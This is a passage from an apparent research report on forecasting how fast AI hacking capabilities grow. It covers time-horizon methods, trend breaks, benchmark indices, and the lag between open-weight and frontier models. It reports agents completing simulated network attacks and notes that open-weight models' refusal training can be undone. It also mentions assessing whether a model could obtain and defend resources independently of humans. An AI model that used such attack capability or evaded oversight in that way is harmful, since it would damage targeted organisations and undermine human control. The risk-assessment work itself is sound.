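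Fitting the line to a long period makes the slope more stable, because the period includes more models and a wider range of dates, but it may average over two different rates of progress. A short period describes the present better if the rate has changed, but it includes few models. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it was based on seven frontier models. Starting the line where the points seem to bend upwards also makes a steep slope more likely, because part of the bend may be chance. The usual interval does not include this source of error, because it is calculated as if the starting date were fixed in advance.

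Published intervals often leave out other uncertainty too. For their main estimate of 207 days, Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They used a bootstrap, randomly redrawing groups of tasks, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and fitting the line again each time. The interval shows how much the slope might change with different tasks, but it takes the list of models as fixed. For the date of a one-month horizon, they also redrew the models and varied the method, which gave an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. They added that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which the calculation excluded.

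Errors in the line's level matter less than errors in its slope. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, from a one-month horizon. If the true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would make it 4.8 years later.

### What selecting the records does

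Standard formulas for these intervals assume that the errors are independent and average to zero. The errors in the frontier series meet neither condition. A model can set a record by being better than its predecessors or by getting lucky on the test.

The more models are tested, the more luck inflates the best result. If five equally good models come out in the same quarter, and each measurement has a random error of 0.5 doublings, the best of the five results will be on average 0.58 doublings too high. Suppose testers measured one model per quarter at the start of a series and five at the end, 15 months later. If the bias grew steadily, it would add about 0.04 doublings a month to the slope, and a true doubling time of 5 months would appear to be 4.2 months. Once a lucky result has set a record, slightly better models with typical errors will not appear in the series.

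The record may also have gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat it as a complete list of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If testers are more likely to measure models that seem impressive, the gaps are another form of selection.

Models released close together share methods, and often a developer, so their errors are correlated. A forecaster learns less about the long-run rate from six models from two companies, all trained with the same new technique, than from six independent results, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

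### Growth that speeds up or levels off

The straight line also assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.7 months, the 7.2 doublings to a working week would take 25 months instead of 34, and any number of doublings would take less than 47 months. Kwa and colleagues think such growth is possible if AI takes over more of AI research. They also point out that a system able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential before such a system appeared. But they expect limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat.

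They nonetheless kept the straight line, which has only two adjustable parameters and explained at least 96% of the variation among 12 frontier models. A curve with more parameters would fit the past results at least as well, but would be more likely to fit chance variation in them.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a coming plateau as well as they support continued exponential growth. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, is 6 June 2025, before the last models in their data. They explain the earlier growth as two S-curves multiplied together, one for basic language models and a later one for training models to reason. On this view, progress looks exponential only while new breakthroughs keep arriving.

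An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. This fit put the inflection point in mid-2025, when models had horizons of roughly an hour and a half, so it implied a ceiling of around three hours. Later results exceeded that ceiling, so this particular curve was wrong. METR added a result of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and by June 2026 even the lowest of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours.

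Part of the error comes from how Ge and colleagues fitted their curve. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR works with its logarithm. Missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes therefore counts a hundred times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by two minutes, although the second miss is proportionally larger. As a result, a few recent models with long horizons determined the curve. However, their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and a good fit to past data cannot rule out a later plateau.

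The early part of an S-curve is little help in estimating its ceiling. The curve is *C*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))), where *C* is the ceiling, *k* the growth rate and *m* the inflection date. Long before *m*, this is almost exactly *C* × e^(−*km*) × e^(*kt*), an ordinary exponential. Data from that period can determine *k* and the product *C* × e^(−*km*), but a higher ceiling with a later inflection fits equally well. METR says it did not fit such a curve because small differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings.

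Forecasters can extrapolate time horizons without assuming an upper limit. Percentage scores cannot pass 100, so forecasters need to fit an S-curve to them and usually have to assume where it levels off. Pimpale and colleagues set this limit at 100% for Cybench. For RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches the expert baseline, they used 1.67, the average of the test designers' estimates of the best achievable results.

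The assumed ceiling can determine the forecast. Suppose scores on an exploit test rose from 10% to 40% in a year. If the ceiling is 100%, scores are forecast to reach 60% in about 5 more months. If faulty tasks limit scores to 65%, the forecast is 11 months, and if they limit scores to 60%, the forecast is that no model will ever reach it. ExploitGym's ceiling may be about that low.

### Trend break or outlier?

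When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded AISI's trend in the spring of 2026, AISI could not tell whether they were isolated exceptions or the start of a faster trend. They could also reflect a permanent jump, after which later models improve from the new level at the old pace.

The straight-line model treats a jump as an error specific to one release and predicts that the next will fall back towards the line. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compared this with a random walk with drift. In a random walk with drift, each step is an average gain plus a random shock, and all shocks are permanent, so the next forecast starts from the latest result rather than the old line. Farmer and Lafond tested both models on the costs of 53 technologies, using only data from before each forecast, and found the random walk more accurate on average, especially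 over short periods. Trends in their data sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

The random walk starts from the last of the six invented releases, measured at 33.8 minutes, and takes its rate from the first and last results alone. This gives a doubling time of 4.1 months and puts the threshold 16 months away instead of 20. The uncertainty is much greater because shocks accumulate. The gains between releases vary so much that the 95% interval for the average gain includes zero, so the crossing date has no upper limit. Under the other assumption, the range was 10 to 54 months, and six results are too few to tell which assumption is right. AI capability may also behave differently from the cost of solar panels or computer memory, so Farmer and Lafond's result is only suggestive here.

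A new trend takes a long time to detect. In the invented series, a seventh model, released three months after the sixth, would have to reach 3.7 times the horizon on the trend line to rise above the 95% prediction interval. If the rate of progress doubled immediately after the sixth release, the seventh model should reach only 1.5 times the horizon on the old line. A typical model would not leave the old prediction interval until the fifth release after the change, 15 months later. Comparing the slope of the new releases with that of the old ones is somewhat quicker, but still needs about four new releases for an even chance of detecting the change.

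That calculation assumes the forecaster knows when the break happened. Usually they don't, and the standard tool is a scan based on the Chow test. For every possible break date, the forecaster fits one line to the models released before it and another to those released after, then measures how much the two lines reduce the squared error compared with a single line. The date with the largest reduction is the candidate. Because the scan picks the best of many dates, the forecaster must compare that reduction with the largest one the same scan would find in data with no break.

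In *TasteVal*, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues (2026) ran such a scan on a test of how well models choose machine learning experiments. One measure was how much less computing power a model needed than the best human expert to reach the same score. This measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025, then every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). When they plotted it against general capability instead of time, the break appeared at the same model, and chance would produce a break that strong only 0.3% of the time.

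The second measure compared the final scores. Its strongest candidate for a break fell on the same day, but a result that large had a 12% probability if there was no break. Jaffe and colleagues therefore kept a single line, although the same experiments had shown a break on the first measure. The break date was also uncertain. It fell on 11 December 2025 in only 48% of resamples, and mostly on neighbouring releases in the rest.

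*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports much faster detection in a simulation using a capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But it reported an acceleration whenever the second slope was sufficiently steeper than the first, without testing whether chance could explain the difference. In simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a real acceleration is under way in one out of five periods and the method never misses one, only about 40% of its alarms will be real. The paper recommends the method for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

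On real data, the same method placed a break in April 2024. Progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the factor of two that the method required. Kwa and colleagues had seen a similar change in METR's horizons, whose doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. The agreement between the two series is better evidence than either alone, although they include many of the same models.

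A single new model is weak evidence of the new rate of progress. According to the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's estimates of how much progress had sped up with Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times. The model came out two months after its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, so it represented between four and nine months of progress at the old rate. The post uses roughly the middle of the range, a threefold speed-up, as a guess at the future trend, and concedes that this is naive. The guess assumes that the next models will repeat the jump.

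### Setting a bound instead of a date

A developer deciding whether to continue training often needs to know only whether a model could cross a threshold before the next round of tests. This is easier to forecast than the date of crossing, because the forecast covers a short period and needs only an upper limit. METR took this approach when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

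METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then estimated how high OpenAI's models might get over the next six months:

1. It redrew its data many times. Each draw gave both a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so that the two uncertainties were combined.
2. In each draw, it moved the model's horizon 60 days into the past before extending the trend, in case OpenAI had had an equally capable model internally before the release. At a four-month doubling time, this alone raises the projection by a factor of 1.4.
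3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one in forty exceeded.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would stay below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its ceiling. It judged that a model that still failed at least half of all tasks longer than this was unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold, or to obtain and defend the resources to run independently of humans. METR was assessing these two dangers, not misuse for hacking.

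The approach works even when the data cannot support a date. In the invented example, the upper end of the prediction interval six months after the last release is 5.3 hours, well below the threshold of 8.5 hours. A forecaster could say that a crossing within six months is unlikely, although the same data put the date anywhere from 10 to 54 months away. Even if the growth rate doubled immediately, a typical model would reach only 2.8 hours by then. The bound leaves some room for faster growth, but a sudden jump of two doublings on top of the old trend would use up nearly all of it.

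METR's conclusion assumes no trend break, such as an exceptional algorithmic advance or an especially large increase in computing power. METR could not estimate the probability of such a break from test scores. OpenAI gave METR confidential information relevant to its assumptions, and METR accepted this information without independently verifying it. An outsider without such access would have to loosen the bound or shorten the period.

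METR's tests also could not reliably measure long horizons. METR calculated that a hypothetical agent matching the best real agent on each task would have had a horizon of only about 10 hours on its tests, which was already below the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026, METR had added more long tasks but still considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it could not have told with confidence whether a model was just under or just over the 20-hour ceiling.

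## How fast is the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete growing?

Most recent studies find that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles about every five months. Their estimates of the length itself differ much more. For models available in the first half of 2025, one study found six minutes and another found about an hour. Forecasters need a time horizon for each model to extrapolate the trend, and testers have to make many choices to estimate one.

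### From human times to a horizon

The method comes from exam design. Item response theory, which statisticians developed for marking tests, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the gap between the two. METR's main idea, as Peters explains, was to use the time a human expert needs as a measure of a task's difficulty. The estimate then takes four steps:

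1. Testers time human experts on each task. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
2. They run the model on every task. METR makes six attempts at each, then looks for cheating and checks that the model had enough tokens.
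3. They fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer, to the model's results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. They repeat this for other models, plot the horizons against release dates, and fit a trend.

The curve in the third step can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × (log2 *H* − log2 *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table shows the curve for an invented model with an *H* of two hours and a *b* of 0.6.

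| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2.3 doublings shorter. If horizons double every five months, models will reach 80% reliability on two-hour tasks about a year after they first reach 50%. The 99% horizon is 36 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

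An attacker who can retry without being noticed may be satisfied with a 50% success rate, since at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time. But attempts at the same task are often far from independent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where retrying helps.

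A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Searching ten million words for a few relevant passages doesn't count as a long task either, because many copies of a model could each search a part. Some of the work of finding software flaws can be divided in the same way, so a model could become much more useful for finding flaws in bulk without any change in its time horizon.

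### METR's series for software

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of roughly an hour on software tasks. In their exponential trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that this trend fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The 50% and 80% horizons grew at very similar rates.

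The result was more sensitive to the human completion times. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real programming problems, using annotators' estimates of how long each problem would take a person. On these problems, the horizon doubled in under three months instead of seven. The annotators had probably underestimated the easier problems by more than the harder ones, which makes older models look weaker and the trend steeper.

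Kwa and colleagues also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. An expert who already knew the system would need much less time.

In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few very long tasks, and it had guessed more of the human completion times for those than for shorter tasks.

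METR later added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave new estimates on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the update, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. The increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September fits this rate reasonably well, since it amounts to 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This is a weak check because the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide.

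A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, had estimated the same rate but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on it, which they can't keep doing once it takes up a large share of their computing power. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, but it is an average over many months, so a slowdown would take some time to show up.

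### The hacking studies

Peters applied METR's method to hacking in mid-2025, as a self-funded hobby project. The 552 tasks came from five sets. Of these, 362 were terminal commands that take an expert between a second and four minutes. The other 190 were capture-the-flag tasks, ranging from beginners' puzzles that take seconds or minutes to Cybench problems that took the first successful team up to 25 hours. The best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take experts six minutes, and this 50% horizon was doubling about every five months.

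Peters wrote that models would reach tasks a full week long in a little over five years at that rate, but the same rate implies about 3.6 years for a 40-hour working week.

The trend is based on seven models, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. Peters assumed that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could only continue a text, would fail every capture-the-flag task. Extrapolating back from a six-minute horizon in June 2025 with a five-month doubling time gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second. No task in the study was that short, so the start of the trend depends on extending a curve beyond the data. The earliest models also have a large influence on the slope. Among the latest models, the small o4-mini slightly outperformed the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters thinks this was most likely chance, since each model had only one attempt at each task.

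Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, found a much longer horizon in a live contest (*Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation*, 2025). Outside teams entered AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a hacking competition with about 8,000 teams. The agents could reliably solve challenges that took the median human participant up to an hour. Peters relied largely on the fastest teams' times, so the same challenge would count as longer in Palisade's study.

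Peters then founded Lyptus Research to do a larger study. Peters planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, so that not all the long tasks would come from competitions, and to run each model several times. The finished study used tasks from seven benchmarks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate the human times for 291 tasks.

Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024. The newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 (both from February 2026), had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours with two million tokens per attempt. Both horizons were longer than either trend predicted.

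AISI has its own suite, which tests skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacking websites. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, or growing roughly threefold a year, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the length at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown roughly sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete longer tasks than either trend predicted.

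AISI also used METR's published results to calculate how quickly the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability was doubling. It had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. This makes it less likely that the fast growth in the length of hacking tasks comes from something peculiar to AISI's tasks.

| Study | Source of human times | Horizon | Doubling time | Growth per year |
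|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Estimates and first solves in competitions | 6 minutes at 50% (mid-2025) | 5 months since 2019 | 5.3× |
| Palisade | Median participant in a competition | About 1 hour (early 2025) | – | – |
| Lyptus | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 3.2 hours at 50% (February 2026) | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 | 2.3×; 4.3× |
| AISI | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% (September 2025) | 8 months, revised to 4.7 since late 2024 | 2.8×; 5.9× |

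### Why the results do not form one series

Peters also worked on the Lyptus study, and the two studies share several sets of tasks. But putting Peters's six minutes and Lyptus's 3.2 hours on one trend line would mean the horizon grew 32-fold, or five doublings, between the first half of 2025 and February 2026. That is a doubling every two months or less, about three times as fast as either study found in its own data. Peters's trend gives only 23 minutes for February 2026 when extended from o3's release in April 2025, and 18 minutes when extended from Gemini 2.5 Pro's release in June.

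Most of the difference between the estimates comes from how they were measured. Peters stopped each capture-the-flag attempt after 15 or 25 tool calls, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens. The human times also came from different people, and CyberGym requires only a crash. Extrapolating back from 3.2 hours with a 5.7-month doubling time gives about 70 minutes for June 2025. Lyptus's fitted line would give a somewhat lower figure, because the newest models were above the line. Even so, the result is far above six minutes and not far from Palisade's estimate of one hour.

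AISI's 16-minute horizon also looks less out of place after adjusting for the difference in reliability. If AISI's success curve is as steep as the one in the invented example, a model with a 16-minute horizon at 80% reliability would have a horizon of about 80 minutes at 50%.

Estimates of the growth rate differ less between benchmarks than estimates of the time horizon itself. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a separate machine-learning benchmark. It estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's estimate for the same model. But its doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) is close to the recent estimates for hacking and software.

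The studies agree less over longer periods. Peters found a doubling time of five months since 2019. Lyptus found 5.7 months since 2024, but 9.8 months over the same period as Peters. The similarity between five and 5.7 months therefore comes partly from comparing different periods. A forecaster has better grounds for a doubling time of four to six months since 2024 than for any long-run rate. Even with that rate, the starting level has to come from tests run in the same way as the test that will decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

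### Does human time measure difficulty?

AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. This mismatch matters for a trend if it is worse at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined this using results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. The standard method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

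The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI systems than a two-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

If hacking tasks behave in the same way, small improvements in a model could produce large increases in its horizon within this range. This could explain some of the fast growth in 2025, since AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. If so, growth should have slowed once models passed half an hour. But in METR's software series, the horizon kept doubling every few months as it rose from one hour to about a week, so the flat range can't be the main explanation for those models' growth.

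Fithian's flexible curve also predicted results better than METR's method, so forecasters can correct for some of the problem without giving up time horizons. Fithian suggests publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as testers add longer tasks. AISI keeps using human times because it considers them more objective than the alternatives. Peters sees "legibility" as the main advantage, because a policymaker can understand a statement about six-minute tasks without knowing the benchmark.

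How long a task takes a human also doesn't capture some factors that could make hacking harder for AI than programming. Peters suggests that attackers often have to explore for a long time with little feedback, and that one wrong step can ruin an exploit, whereas programmers can usually see an error and fix it. These differences might explain part of the tenfold gap between Peters's horizon for hacking and METR's for software, although the later studies found much longer horizons for hacking.

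### From puzzles to whole attacks

Most tasks in these studies have a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. In hacking, the equivalent difficulty is combining many techniques into an attack. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate security tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which require a sequence of connected steps. A forecast based only on the separate tasks would have overestimated this model.

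Later models did much better on simulated networks. AISI's July estimate of a 14-hour horizon at 80% reliability, with 50 million tokens, is roughly consistent with Mythos Preview completing "The Last Ones", a 20-hour attack on an undefended network, in 6 of 10 attempts. Peters warned in Lyptus Research's funding request, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, that benchmark results can overstate current abilities, because attacking an organisation with even moderately good defenders is a very different problem.

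Success on a single target can also change much faster than the horizon. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that, on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted route, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run.

The curve in the invented example rises too gradually to predict such a sudden change. On that curve, going from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length takes 7.3 doublings, or more than two years at METR's latest rate. The rise is gradual because the curve averages over many tasks, some of which the model always solves and some of which it never solves. One new skill can move a particular target from never solved to always solved. A time horizon is therefore better for forecasting the share of week-long tasks that models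 will complete than the month in which they will first break into a particular kind of system.

### The cost of longer tasks

Like METR and AISI, Lyptus had too few long tasks. The best guess of METR's Joel Becker was that the most recent models would solve all of Lyptus's tasks, and Peters agreed that they would if given larger token budgets. Becker praised the study's human time estimates and thought it compared favourably with AISI's, but was a sympathetic reviewer, having recommended the grants that funded it.

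According to Lyptus, hiring two professionals to attack a company's systems with its consent costs about $30,000 a week. At that rate, timing three experts on each of 20 week-long tasks would cost about $900,000. The two grants for Lyptus's study came to $73,000.

Without more long tasks, a forecaster can still use the trend over the range of task lengths where testers have enough tasks, and give a lower bound for models beyond that range. This limitation matters little if the threshold is within the range. But if the threshold corresponds to weeks of expert work, the forecast depends on an extrapolation that testers can't check with today's tasks. AISI says its results don't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

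### When can anyone download the same ability?

The horizons above are for the best models, most of which are available only through their developers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. For a government preparing for widespread misuse, the date when an open-weight model reaches a threshold may matter more than the date when the first model does.

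Testers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. Lyptus estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the frontier. This equals Lyptus's estimate of the recent doubling time, so GLM-5 had about half the horizon expected of a frontier model at that date.

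In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The institute had earlier used outside data to estimate a similar gap in general abilities, of 4 to 8 months.

The lag was longer for more complex attacks. On AISI's 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. On the network "The Last Ones", it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the separate tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence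 because it has few such tests.

Open-weight models now take less time to match the abilities of closed models, but the best closed models are at least as far ahead in ability as before, because horizons are growing faster. When horizons doubled every eight months, a lag of 6 to 10 months meant that the best closed model had a horizon 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as that of the best open-weight model. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means a horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

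These estimates suggest that an open-weight model would match the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners could use from 7 April 2026, between August and November 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September after rating it Critical, would have an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027, or between March and July 2027 if the older lag of 6 to 10 months applies. Since the lag seems to grow with the complexity of the attack, the later dates are more plausible for the whole range of abilities that led to the Critical rating.

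AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The first evidence came from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make available for download later that month. A joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

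The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says these results fit AISI's 4-to-7-month lag. But Kimi K3 came out only three months after Mythos Preview, so it would have trailed that model whether the lag was four months or a year.

The same article reports that a US government adviser accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. If open-weight developers depend on distillation, they may take longer to match models that few people can use, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted.

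The measured lag also applies only to abilities that an open-weight model has just matched. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6's performance on separate tasks after four months, but users who wanted an open-weight model with slightly more ability had to wait for a later release. However, users can improve an open-weight model after its release with better scaffolds or more training, and AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated what these models could do.

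A low price may partly make up for a model's lower ability. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 70 would succeed about three quarters of the time. But if the model always gets stuck at the same step, extra runs won't help, and the attacker will have to wait for a better model.

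## Can combining many benchmarks make up for a short series?

Series of hacking scores are short partly because the best models often saturate a test within a year or two. But many models have results on both an old test and a newer one. Forecasters can use this overlap to build a capability index, which puts both tests and all the models on one scale and gives each model a single score. The index covers a much longer period than either test alone.

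### One scale for many tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It predicts each score with a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR uses the same kind of curve for time horizons, but it measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, whereas an index infers it from the models' scores.

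The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles). To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

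Suppose three models, P, Q and R, have taken two tests, and both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | – | −1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | – | 73% | 4 |

The scores depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the forecaster can set the old test's difficulty at 0. On the curve, P's 27% on that test then means an ability of −1, and Q's 88% means an ability of 2. Q scored 27% on the new test, so its ability is one unit below that test's difficulty, which must be 3. R scored 73% on the new test, so its ability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. R is therefore five units more able than P, although they never took the same test.

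The whole comparison depends on Q. If Q had scored 95% on the old test instead of 88%, R's estimated ability would rise by almost a full unit. A seven-point error in Q's score on the new test would move R's estimate by less than half as much. Scores near the maximum are less reliable for linking tests because a few percentage points there correspond to a large difference in ability.

The estimated distance between models also depends on each test's slope. If the new test had a slope of 2, Q and R would be one unit apart instead of two, and the curve would fit all four scores just as well. To find the slope, the forecaster needs more models with middling scores on both tests.

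The Rosetta Stone study used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. It then found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing the scores. The fit did not use release dates, yet the best models' abilities rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The rate hardly depended on the choice of benchmarks. In 100 trials that each dropped some benchmarks at random, the median rate was 0.54.

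### How much better measurement helps

Combining benchmarks into an index can make each model's score less noisy, but it doesn't add any frontier models to the series. In the earlier example of six invented releases, the models' horizons typically differed from the trend by 0.5 doublings, and the estimated time to the threshold ranged from 10 to 54 months. If combining tests halved those errors, the range would narrow to 14 to 31 months with the same six releases, and the interval for the doubling time would shrink from 3.2–11 months to 3.9–6.9 months.

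Averaging four equally noisy tests would halve the error if their errors were independent. But a low token budget or a weak scaffold can lower scores on several tests at once. Some of the scatter also comes from real differences between models, since some are more capable than others released around the same time, and adding tests can't remove it.

Epoch AI's general index shows how much uncertainty can remain even with plenty of data. Its current trend is based on 13 record-setting models released between September 2024 and June 2026. For a new record-setting model in early December 2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval ran from about three months behind the trend to five months ahead.

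### Epoch AI's cyber index

Cybench was the only hacking test among the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone study. Epoch AI therefore built a separate cyber index in June 2026 from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models develop exploits. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners used was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

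Both models were therefore probably ahead of the trend, but how far ahead is uncertain, especially for Mythos Preview. Its interval extends further up than down, probably in part because it scored near the maximum on several tests, and such scores don't put an upper limit on estimates of its ability.

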